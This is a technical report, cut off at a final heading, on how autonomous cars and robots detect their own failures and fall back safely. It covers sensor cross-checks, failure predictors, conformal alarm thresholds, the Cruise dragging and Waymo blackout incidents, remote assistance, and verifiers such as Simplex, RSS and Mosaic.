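
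Another kind of monitor uses one sensor to predict another's readings. For example, the faulty lidar drifts by half a meter per scan, slowly enough to get past a Kalman filter's gate. At ten scans per second, this drift throws off the lidar's estimate of a car's speed by 5 meters per second. Radar measures speed directly, so its readings would conflict with the lidar's within a few scans.

Comparing sensor outputs can't by itself show which sensor is right, so an object that only the lidar detects sets off the same alarm whether it is a pedestrian or vapor.

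Checking for disagreement also misses errors that the sensors share. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, when at least one detector missed an object, both missed it about half the time, leaving no disagreement to flag in those cases. An alarm for every disagreement would have gone off for almost a third of all objects, so engineers would need to decide which disagreements matter.

### Uncertain models and unfamiliar inputs

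Variation in a neural network's outputs can also be a warning sign. One method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Another trains several copies separately and measures how much their outputs differ.

Researchers often score monitors by AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A coin toss scores 50 and a perfect monitor scores 100. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the endpoint of the path planned by the driving network UniAD varied. As an alarm signal, this variation scored 64 when parts of the network were switched off and 60 across five separately trained copies. Scores were also low for robot models. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection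 in vision-language-action models (VLAs), tested four measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. They averaged 54 to 62 on new tasks.

One reason for the low scores is that uncertainty about a path is different from danger. A planner may be uncertain which of two safe paths to take around a parked van. Worse, five networks trained on the same recordings may all plan the same path into an obstacle that none of them has learned to recognize. Measuring how much the networks differ cannot reveal this error.

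Some monitors instead check whether the input resembles the training data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues use a large pretrained vision network to convert each training image into a list of numbers, then model which lists are common. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its list is unlikely under that model. The method covers strange objects and strange conditions, such as fog, and needs no access to the driving network.

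When Keser and colleagues removed the riskiest images from a set of Indian road scenes, networks trained on another city dataset labeled the rest up to 5.8 points more accurately. At least part of that gain probably comes from leaving out hard images, which a moving car can't do. An alarm that responds to unfamiliar images may also go off at a truck with a harmless but unusual paint job, and miss a pedestrian whom glare has erased from an image of ordinary asphalt.

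### Conformal prediction

A monitor that outputs a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold using past runs. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest alarm score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th smallest of these. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm.

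For n runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With only eight runs and α = 10%, k is 9. There is no ninth score, so the method sets no finite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm.

This guarantee holds for any network, however its scores are distributed. But it assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run could swap places with any recorded run without changing the statistics. A new city, a new task or the first snow of the year can break that assumption.

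In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction in simulated cruise control to bound the error in each prediction of what the car and the vehicle ahead will do next. They also calculate how much less reliable the bound can become when the road differs from the recorded data. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two, the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − α − ε, where α is the chance of failure allowed when there is no difference. With α = 10% and ε = 20%, the minimum probability falls from 90% to 70%. In practice ε is hard to know, and Zhou and colleagues did not estimate it.

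The guarantee may also cover only a single step. A bound that holds 90% of the time for one step doesn't hold throughout 90% of drives. Zhou and colleagues' simulated drives last up to 500 steps of a tenth of a second. Even if the bound held 99.9% of the time at each step and its failures were independent, it would hold throughout only 61% of 500-step drives. Using the highest score from each complete run, as in the 99-run example, avoids this problem but requires many complete runs.

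An alarm threshold set using successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that output random numbers would meet that limit on false alarms.

### Collisions with objects the planner had detected

Xiong and colleagues also built a monitor for the planned path itself. They left four end-to-end planners unchanged and trained a small additional network to predict whether each planned path would lead to a collision. They counted a path as a collision if it came within 1 meter of a road user during the next three seconds. The planners worked from recorded drives and never controlled the car, so these collisions were not actual crashes.

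The best version of the monitor reads the planner's internal data and each road user's predicted position relative to the planned path. The researchers trained it on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 150 others, totaling 50 minutes of driving. Between 7% and 8% of the planned paths counted as collisions.

They grouped consecutive collisions into episodes, then set the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms. The table shows the percentage of collision episodes the monitor detected.

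| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | Every minute | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| VAD | 33.6 | 45.5 | 70.9 |
| GenAD | 47.8 | 68.7 | 77.4 |
| SparseDrive | 54.0 | 58.4 | 73.4 |

Even with a false alarm every two minutes, the monitor missed about half the episodes. A commercial car would need a far lower false-alarm rate, perhaps one per hour or less, which 50 minutes of data can't measure. Some detections may also have come too late, because an alarm counted as a detection if it came any time from three seconds before an episode until its end.

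A written rule did surprisingly well in the same test. It raises an alarm when the planned path comes too close to where the planner itself predicts another road user will be. At one false alarm per minute, the rule and the trained monitor both detected about 60% of episodes on average. At two per minute, the trained monitor detected 76% and the rule 65%. The rule gives a score of zero whenever the predicted paths stay apart, so lowering its threshold catches few additional collisions.

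In most of the collision samples, the planner had detected the object it was going to hit (70.8% for VAD, 80.4% for SparseDrive, 81.8% for GenAD and 85.1% for UniAD). The error arose later, in prediction or planning. For example, the planner may have misjudged where a cyclist was heading, or predicted it correctly and still planned a path that would hit the cyclist. A sensor monitor alone can't catch such a mistake, because the images were good enough to show the cyclist and the sensors may agree.

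These shares may somewhat overstate how well the planners perceived the scene. A detection counted if it was within 2 meters of the object's true center, even if the planner assigned it low confidence. With a safety margin of 1 meter, a 2-meter position error could cause the collision by itself.

Sensor monitors are still necessary, because 11% to 21% of the collisions involved objects that the planner had missed. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe plans, the trained monitor caught 78.8% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects, but only 17.5% of its collisions with missed objects. UniAD passes on only the objects it is tracking, so the monitor received no position for the rest. On VAD and SparseDrive, the monitor caught collisions with missed objects about as often as collisions with detected ones.

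Xiong and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, in which each alarm made UniAD brake to a stop. Collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%. With a stationary obstacle they fell from 36.6% to 0.6%, but in head-on scenarios only from 85.2% to 55.6%. An approaching vehicle closes the distance much faster, so the same alarm leaves less time to stop. Every scenario in this test was dangerous, so the results don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary drive.

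### Predicting when a robot will fail

Recent failure detectors for VLAs also read the model's internal data. *SAFE* trained a small network on successful and failed attempts by several robot models. The network's two versions scored 77 and 78 on new simulated tasks, well above measures based on output probabilities, and added less than a millisecond per step.

A failure detector can score well even if its alarms come too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had another AI model mark when each failure began, and counted only alarms raised by then. They trained their detector on the robot's behavior before that point and set its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. The table gives average results, in percent, for simulated tasks.

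| Target for false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 35.3 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 72.9 | 37.2 | 61.8 |
| 30 | 28.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 77.3 |

The average false-alarm rate was close to the target on familiar tasks but up to almost twice the target on new tasks, where exchangeability no longer holds.

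Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which sets a threshold only if the data indicate that it will meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum detection rate. When they asked for at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, the method found no acceptable threshold in half of the 14 trials. In the other half, it averaged 15.5% false alarms on new tasks but caught only 37.0% of failures in time. Finding no acceptable threshold is still useful, because engineers learn of the problem before they put the robot to work.

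Results on real robots are weaker or come from very few attempts. On a real robot arm doing new tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector scored 25.8 on a scale where random alarms would score roughly 20. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports better results on a stove task, where its monitor caught eight of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. But operators typically stepped in about two seconds after a failure began, so the typical alarm probably came at about the time the failure began. On a task with cups, the monitor caught eight of 14 failures, including all six involving the second cup, but missed all four involving the first.

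How well a detector works also depends on the robot model. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labeled the start of each failure by hand and tested detectors on three VLAs. On new tasks, their better detector scored 90.5 at telling failing moments from normal ones for π0, but only 66.5 for OpenVLA. OpenVLA plans a single action at a time, so the detector can't check whether successive plans contradict each other. At the detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average failure began, but many alarms could still have been late.

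Some published scores may be too high because failed attempts often last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an example from *RESCUE* (2026) in which merely counting elapsed steps got a perfect score. Controlling for observation time lowered the score of a monitor that tracked the robot's progress from 97.9 to 63.7. *SAFE* may have a similar problem, because one of its two detectors adds up its scores as an attempt goes on.

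### What false alarms cost

A monitor that performs well in tests can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm in practice, because real failures are rarer. Podolinsky and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

chance that an alarm is right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of attempts that fail, D is the share of failures detected and F is the share of successes that cause a false alarm. In the main simulated dataset, 58% of attempts failed. At that failure rate, with the table's values for familiar tasks (D = 72.9% and F = 19.2%), about 84% of alarms would be right.

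If the robot failed only once in 100 attempts, the monitor would catch seven of the ten failures in 1,000 attempts and raise 190 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be right, and an operator who had to respond to every alarm would soon start ignoring them.

Requiring two warning signs reduces false alarms. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its proposed actions are also unusually varied. It still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one sign. But the one-sign version reacts sooner. A car moving at 30 meters per second would travel 15 meters if it waited half a second for the second sign.

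The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Suppose a real danger arises once in 100 hours, and the monitor catches 90% of dangers but raises one false alarm per hour. As before, the losses are 1,000 for a collision, 10 for hard braking and 1 for gentle slowing. Gentle slowing removes 80% of the expected loss from a collision. Without the monitor, the expected loss over 100 hours is 1,000. With it, the expected loss rises to about 1,109 if the car brakes hard at every alarm, but falls to about 381 if the car slows gently. At one false alarm every two minutes, the lowest rate in Xiong and colleagues' table, the false alarms alone would add 3,000 to the expected loss even if the car only slowed gently.

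## Slowing, stopping, pulling over and asking a person

After an alarm, a car needs a safer option than its original plan. It can slow down, ask remote staff, hand over to a driver, pull over or stop where it is. Each of these can be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in 2023, a car moved when it should have stayed still. A large fleet there had the opposite problem in 2025 and kept stopping when it should have moved.

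### The options, from mildest to most drastic

The mildest option is to keep moving, but more slowly and with wider gaps. This makes sense when a closer look may resolve the conflict, or when fog has shortened the car's view. A car that detects obstacles only 20 meters ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time if it is going no faster than about 14 meters per second (52 km/h). But at that speed it may be hit from behind on a freeway where other traffic is moving twice as fast.

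A car can also send a question to remote staff. This requires a working data link, an available staff member and a safe place to wait for the answer. The staff member may be looking at the same camera images that the car's software uses, so both may miss a pedestrian hidden by glare.

If there is a driver, the car can hand over control. But if the driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the road, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 300 meters in that time. The late warnings in the Tesla crashes left drivers far less than ten seconds.

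Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a free space and often change lanes to reach it. It has to do both using sensors it has just flagged as unreliable.

Stopping in the lane needs the least sensor data, because the car only has to detect that the next few meters are clear, so it is the last resort for a car that has lost most of its view. It is tolerable on a quiet street, dangerous just past a bend on a freeway, and worse on a rail crossing or in front of a fire engine.

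### What the rules require

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, mainly specifies who performs the fallback. At level 2, the driver supervises constantly and takes over when necessary. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car signals them to. At levels 4 and 5, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a safer state than its definition requires. BSI, the British standards body, at first described it in its glossary, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, BSI weakened this to something close to SAE's definition, which only requires the stop to reduce the risk. A car stopped in a live traffic lane could meet the revised definition but hardly the original.

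On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted them as both UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

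The drafters changed the state the car has to reach from a "minimal risk condition" to a *mitigated risk condition*. Under draft guidance archived by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance doesn't specify how or where the car stops, but its examples include the lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot.

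Two proposals from April 2026 show how much this leaves to the manufacturer. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that systems with and without a human to fall back on must both aim to stop in a safe location. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the draft reporting rules covered failures to reach the stopped condition, but not a completed stop in an unsafe place, so a car that stopped across the doors of a fire station would not have to be reported in that category.

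The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets more specific rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. A car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself, and may leave that condition when a person switches it to manual and drives it. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside. This is sensible in a parking garage, where waiting a second for a better position does almost no harm.

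US federal regulators have no comparable rule. They have announced plans for safety standards for driverless cars, but for now they rely largely on investigations and recalls.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and then fled. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports commissioned by Cruise, including a partly redacted technical analysis.

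| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
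| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute before it lost her. It would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It braked later, for an unidentified obstacle that the software assumed might be a person.

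The software misclassified the collision because it had lost track of the woman. To determine where an impact had come from, it used the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. At that moment the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the software tracked her only intermittently. It classified the collision as a side impact, although she had first made contact with the front bumper.

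Pulling over with a person under the car caused severe injuries beyond those from the impact, though it would have been reasonable after a scrape along the side. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault, so the parts apparently worked as designed.

There were several signs that something was badly wrong. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Two seconds into the pull-over, the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph because her body was resisting the car's motion. This wheel slip finally made the car stop, although the software still had not recognized that a person was there. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

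Suppose, in the calculation from earlier in the report, that dragging a person has a loss of 1,000 and blocking a city lane for a minute has a loss of 1. The car should then wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 1,000. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just hit an object it presumed to be a person and can no longer locate it.

Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. The public had criticized Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic, and he suspects that this led the designers to want the car to clear the road quickly.

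California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, after the company had failed to bring up the dragging with regulators. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### What remote staff can do

Waiting for a person is safer only if the person can help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports on seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff in early 2026. These workers generally answer a question or approve a plan while the car's software does the driving, but Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

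The senator's staff were worried about transmission delays. Waymo gave average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those in the Philippines, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. A car at 15 meters per second travels nearly 4 meters in 250 milliseconds, which would matter much more to someone steering it than to someone advising a car that has stopped. For a stopped car, the wait for a person to become free is usually the bigger problem. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help.

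If the link fails, several companies' cars pull over or otherwise stop. This assumes that the car can find a safe place to stop without the help it asked for.

The person's answer can also be wrong. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car had asked the worker to resolve an uncertainty, and its software apparently gave the answer more weight than the stop sign.

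### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

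The checks were reasonable because a signal that looks dark may be a working light hidden by glare, and a car that treats a red light as a four-way stop may drive into cross traffic. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark and the camera misses a lit lamp equally rarely. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50% chance of being dark.

A traffic signal is far more likely to be out during a blackout than at other times. If half of the signals in the area have no power, one that looks dark is almost certainly out. A car that doesn't know about the blackout still asks a person about the signal, and so does every other car in the area.

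Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They handled the first hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

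Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars in the area, an average of about two per car. Some accounts mistakenly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of the stops were due to congestion and other ordinary causes. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo later told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). City records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

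Small increases in demand can overwhelm a help desk. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. If each answers one request a minute, most cars get a quick answer when 60 requests arrive per minute. At 80, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes. Each waiting car also blocks others, which may then need help.

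A post at Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, adds that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each request separately.

Each car's decision to wait may have been reasonable by itself. But five cars waiting at a dark junction can close it, even if one car pausing there for a minute is only a nuisance. Designers who tested the fallback on one car at a time would have missed this, just as testing two sensors separately misses the errors they share. Whether a stop is safe depends on where and when the car stops, and on how many other cars are stopping too. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure lay in operational management, not in the software. But if a fallback depends on a prompt answer from a person, its designers also need to decide what the car does when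 no answer comes.

Waymo has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then treat a dark signal as more likely and send fewer requests. The mark has to be accurate, because if it stays in place after the power returns, a car may too readily classify a light hidden by glare as off.

### Getting out of the way of emergency services

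*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that same day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Even when rides are suspended, the cars still have to cross the dark junctions to park or return to a depot.

In three incidents, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

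- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car so that other crews could get in.
- A stalled car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher who was trying to have it moved was still on hold ten minutes after the first call.

The city had twice messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, first as it dispatched the crews. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reported that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked truck. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline that afternoon and evening. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

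These records probably undercount the problem, because staff were busy with the emergency. The city also says it is hard to separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. The ambulance delay is the strongest evidence, since the city could trace it to one car.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and took responsibility for the gaps in communication. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company had changed its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, or commit at the hearing to feeding the city's messages directly into its software. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

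The problem also occurs outside blackouts. The day before that hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In a letter to developers dated July 8, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told companies to present solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) adds that emergency officials had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly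 Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding".

Emergency scenes are difficult partly because the car's sources of information conflict. The signal is green and the map shows an open street, but a hose lies across the road and a firefighter is holding up a hand. Stopping is the cautious response, but the stopped car may block the next ambulance. It has to recognize that it is in the way and then move, sometimes by reversing or crossing a line that it normally wouldn't. After a collision, however, it should stay put until someone has checked underneath it, so a single rule for stopping cannot cover both situations.

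### Robots that cannot simply freeze

A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually stop easily. Most industrial arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. But a gripper that holds objects by suction can drop them when its pump stops. IEC 60204-1, a safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows a machine to cut power at once, to brake under control before cutting power, or to brake and keep the power on, as an arm holding a glass jar by suction needs to do.

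A walking robot needs power just to stay upright, and often has to keep moving for a moment in order to stop. In the simplest model of walking, the robot is a weight balanced on a leg. To come to rest, it must put a foot down ahead of its center of mass by

distance = v × √(h/g)

where v is its speed, h is the height of its center of mass and g is gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 1 meter per second with a center of mass 0.9 meters up, the distance is about 30 centimeters. If the robot locks its joints in the middle of a stride, it falls. If the only place for that foot is the edge of a stair, it has to take a different step and stop later. A safer fallback is to finish the step and then kneel or sit, provided nobody is standing where it wants to sit.

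A wheeled robot carrying a load can brake only so hard before the load topples. A box tips forward when the deceleration exceeds g times half the box's depth divided by the height of its center of mass. For a box 40 centimeters deep with its center of mass 60 centimeters up, the limit is about 3.3 m/s². A robot carrying it at 1.5 m/s could brake at 3 m/s² and stop in 38 centimeters. Braking at 6 m/s² would halve that distance but topple the box. If a child is 30 centimeters away, the robot should brake at the higher rate and let the box fall, unless it would fall on the child.

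### How a robot decides to ask

A robot that has time to spare can ask a person instead of stopping. Asking every time would make it useless, so it needs a rule for when a question is worthwhile. Ren and colleagues proposed an influential one in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). Their system, KnowNo, works with a language model that plans the robot's next step:

1. The model writes several possible next steps and assigns each a probability of being right.
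2. The robot discards every step whose probability is below a threshold.
3. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model might give the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. If the threshold is 0.2, both bowls remain as options and the robot asks which one to use, but if it is 0.4, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot picks it up without asking.

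KnowNo sets the threshold using conformal prediction on example tasks for which people have marked the right step. If the designer wants a 90% success rate, the method picks a threshold that keeps the right step among the remaining options at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers the plan but not its physical execution, so the robot may still drop the bowl. It also assumes that new tasks resemble the examples and that the person answers correctly.

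Ren and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates, because a robot could reach any target success rate by asking about everything. They found that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives. The size of the reduction depends on how good the model's probabilities are. If the model gives four options equal probability, the robot either asks every time or misses the target.

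Later work tries to improve those probabilities. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), the robot looks up similar past cases, along with written reasons for the choices people made in them, before it rates its options. This reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. The tests by Yeke and colleagues suggest that many planners instead ask too rarely, even when an instruction is flawed.

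KnowNo's threshold also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Moving the wrong one of two wooden blocks wastes a few seconds, while putting a metal bowl in a microwave can start a fire. If asking a question has a loss of 1 and microwaving the wrong bowl has a loss of 100, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. If moving the wrong block has a loss of 2, the robot should ask only when that chance is above 50%. With two blocks, the likelier one is never more than 50% likely to be wrong, so the robot can pick it without asking.

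## Independent checks on a learned model's actions

An *independent safety checker* is a simpler component that accepts, corrects or replaces a learned model's proposed action before it reaches the brakes or motors. It can act much faster than a person, who takes seconds to answer a question, which is too slow when a car is about to drive into cross traffic. The checker only has to detect dangerous actions and have a safer one ready, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a large network.

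### The Simplex architecture

The classic version of this pattern is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify fully
- a baseline controller, which performs modestly but is simple enough to verify
- a decision module, which chooses between them

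The decision module uses the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. The advanced controller stays in control only while its next command would keep the system inside that region.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the baseline controller simply brakes at a rate b. At speed v and distance d from the obstacle, the car can recover if d is at least v²/(2b). If the learned model proposes an acceleration a for the next control period, T, the decision module accepts it only if

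d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 20 meters per second, with b = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the car needs 27.0 meters to hold its speed for one more period and then brake to a stop, or 27.5 meters if it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that period. With 27.2 meters left, the module would let the model hold the car's speed but not accelerate. One period later, it would override the model and brake.

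This protection works however bad the model's proposals are, but it depends on correct values for d, v and b. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the module should step in at 42 meters. A module still set to 8 m/s² would step in about 15 meters too late.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the obstacle ahead is usually another moving car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gives a minimum following distance:

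d_min = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the self-driving car's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the self-driving car's maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the self-driving car is still speeding up. If both cars are moving at 20 meters per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², then

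d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 meters

When the gap is shorter than this, the car must respond by braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the self-driving car is also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap falls to about 13 meters. Cautious values give a 40-meter gap that other drivers will keep cutting into, and the car has to slow down each time.

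RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden pedestrians. Mobileye argues that cars will not collide if they all follow the rules. But that argument assumes the positions and speeds are correct, and the paper deals with sensing errors separately.

### Two planners and one verifier

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combined two planners and checked both with the same verifier. One is a version of FlowDrive, a learned planner, with some hand-written trajectory selection added. The other is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the roadwork simulations in *Dash2Sim*. At each step:

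1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The verifier assumes that other road users will keep their current velocity. It rejects any trajectory that would lead to a collision within two seconds for which the self-driving car would be at fault.
3. Mosaic scores the remaining trajectories for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one.
4. If both planners' trajectories fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

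The researchers tested Mosaic on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded traffic, and on interPlan, a set of 80 scenes that are more unusual. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, other traffic replays its recorded movements | 92.84 | 94.81 | **95.56** |
| nuPlan, other traffic reacts | 92.12 | 92.96 | **94.18** |
| interPlan | 41.23 | 44.05 | **54.10** |

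Mosaic gained most on interPlan. In ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, each planner scored 0 on its own and Mosaic scored 29.8, presumably because it could switch between them partway through a scene. In ten construction zones, it did no better than either planner.

To measure the verifier's contribution, Le Large and colleagues counted at-fault collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with reacting traffic.

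| Setup | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive with its original check | 25 |
| PDM-Closed with the new verifier | 17 |
| FlowDrive with the new verifier | 15 |
| Both planners with the new verifier (Mosaic) | 16 |

The verifier and its emergency stop prevented 24 of 40 collisions, while the second planner made no clear difference. Part of the improvement over the original checks comes from stronger braking, since those checks braked at about half the new rate. They also worked only below 5 meters per second. The collision count normally leaves out cases where another car hits the self-driving car from behind, so it would not show much of the harm from unnecessary braking.

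The second planner helped avoid emergency stops. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's proposal in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%, but rejected both in only 0.12%. Joint rejections were still about 70 times as frequent as they would be if the rejections were independent. Some situations are dangerous whatever the car does, and a wrong prediction by the verifier can rule out both plans.

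The nuPlan benchmark replays recorded detections and treats them as the truth, so the planners, the verifier and the scoring all use the same objects. Five of Mosaic's 16 collisions involved "ghost" or unstable detections that the benchmark counted as real objects. The results therefore show how well the verifier works when everything uses the same detections, but not what happens when a camera and a lidar disagree.

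### A guard on the final command

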